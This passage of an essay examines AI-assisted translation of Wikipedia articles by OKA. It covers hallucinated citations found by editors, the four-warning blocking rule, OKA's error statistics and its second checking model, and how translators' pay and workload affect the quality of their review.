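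Other editors found that some translators had not done this. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* gives several examples. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found nothing about the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text. Other translations had swapped sources, unsourced sentences with no explanation, or broken formatting.

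Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, without looking for the worst cases, and quickly found errors. Editors also complained that many of the translators had poor English. Data Phoenix reports that, according to volunteers, some translators were native speakers of the source language who did not know English well enough to review the result.

The editors adopted a rule for OKA's translators, which 404 Media quotes, but did not ban OKA's translations. A translator who receives four correct warnings within six months about content that its cited source does not support will be blocked if anyone finds another example. Editors may then delete the translator's contributions without checking each one, unless an editor in good standing "is willing to take responsibility" for the content.

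This rule reverses the German presumption, under which a sworn translator's certificate makes a text count as correct until someone proves otherwise. Once a translator is blocked on Wikipedia, their work counts as unreliable until someone else vouches for it. Volunteers can then remove hundreds of articles without checking each one for errors, which saves them work but may also lead them to delete many good translations.

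Zimmermann argues in *Ten thousand translated articles* that the problem was small. He writes that editors had flagged well under 1% of the articles for such problems, and that most of these had faults in only a small part of the text. But counting flagged articles can miss errors, because a false citation goes unnoticed until a reader looks up the source. Lebleu's spot check suggests that checking turned up more errors, though his sample was too small to give a rate.

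OKA evaluated the drafts itself in late 2025 by tracking translators' corrections to 119 articles across ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About 74% of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. These figures don't include errors the translators missed.

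After the dispute, OKA told its translators not to translate any sentence unless they had personally checked that a cited source supported it. It also added a second language model, which compares the finished draft with the original and lists discrepancies and omissions. Zimmermann told 404 Media that initial findings suggested this was "highly effective", but gave no figures. He agreed that AI checking AI can fail at high rates and described the second model as a complement to human review.

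The second model should be good at finding paragraphs that the first one invented, because they have no counterpart in the original. It can't detect a citation that was already wrong in the French article, because the two texts would agree, so a person still has to check the cited source. In OKA's evaluation, about a quarter of all corrections addressed weaknesses in the original, and a comparison would have had little chance of prompting them.

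English Wikipedia then set conditions for everyone who translates with AI. On 20 March 2026, its editors voted 40 to 2 to ban using language models to write or revise articles, except for translation and light copyediting, according to Quartz. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires translators to know both languages well enough to confirm the text is accurate. They must remove anything the AI has invented and make sure the translation fairly reflects the original article's sources. They can keep an unreviewed draft outside the main encyclopedia, but must label it as needing review.

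The guideline is more specific than the health rule about what the reviewer must check, but translators judge their own competence. This is less risky for Wikipedia than for a hospital, because Wikipedia's articles and sources are open to anyone, and a false citation can be corrected even years later. A hospital discharge sheet usually has one reader, who can't compare it with the English.

### Signers under pressure

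A signature may simply give an organisation someone to blame. If a translator has to approve more text than anyone could check properly, errors stay in and the translator takes responsibility for them. The OKA case offers some evidence on this objection, although the two sides describe the working conditions differently.

An OKA job advertisement quoted by 404 Media offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for a translator working the full 40 hours. The listed workload was 5 to 20 published articles a week, depending on their size. Zimmermann denied that there was a quota. He said OKA pays by the hour rather than by the article, and later added in *Ten thousand translated articles* that it offers no bonuses for volume and lets translators choose what to translate.

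The advertised pace leaves between two and eight hours for each article. In OKA's own evaluation, 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. The evaluation may have included unusually long articles, and the advertisement probably dates from an earlier stage, since it mentions only 1,500 published articles. But if nine hours is typical of careful work, a translator who published 20 articles a week could have checked only four or five of them properly, though all 20 would have carried the same account name.

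Zimmermann acknowledged that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, which supports the idea that hurried reviewers let more errors through. He attributed the output to individual enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA, though he had an interest in that explanation. An expected range of articles can also feel like a quota to a contractor who could easily lose the work. Lebleu worried that more uncertainty about the translators' duties could leave them with too many responsibilities, and noted that independent contractors do not necessarily have employees' protections.

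The four-warning rule gives translators a reason to slow down. If editors issue a warning for 1% of a translator's articles, someone who publishes 5 articles a week produces 130 in six months and can expect one or two warnings. Someone who publishes 20 a week produces 520 and can expect about five, which is enough for a block. The second translator is no more careless per article, but a block depends on the number of warnings rather than the share of articles with errors, so speed alone increases the risk. A translator who speeds up and becomes more careless would reach the limit even sooner.

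That incentive works only if translators are free to publish less. If OKA expected 20 articles a week and replaced anyone who fell behind, translators would have to choose between losing the job for working too slowly and losing it for getting blocked, and their replacements would face the same choice. The text would improve only when OKA changed its expectations.

Something like that did happen. Zimmermann writes that the editors' findings convinced him to invest more in verification, even where it reduces efficiency. He could change the instructions and the pace of work, and the blame reached him partly because the dispute was public. No experiment has compared signers with and without a quota, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the case suggests that accountability improves the text more when it also falls on whoever sets the workload.

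The US health rule is better designed in this respect because it places the duty on the hospital, which decides how many translators to hire and how long they get for each page. A hospital can weaken that incentive by outsourcing the review to a company that pays by the word and accepts liability for errors. The translator doing the review then has the least time to check the text, despite having the most to lose from a mistake.
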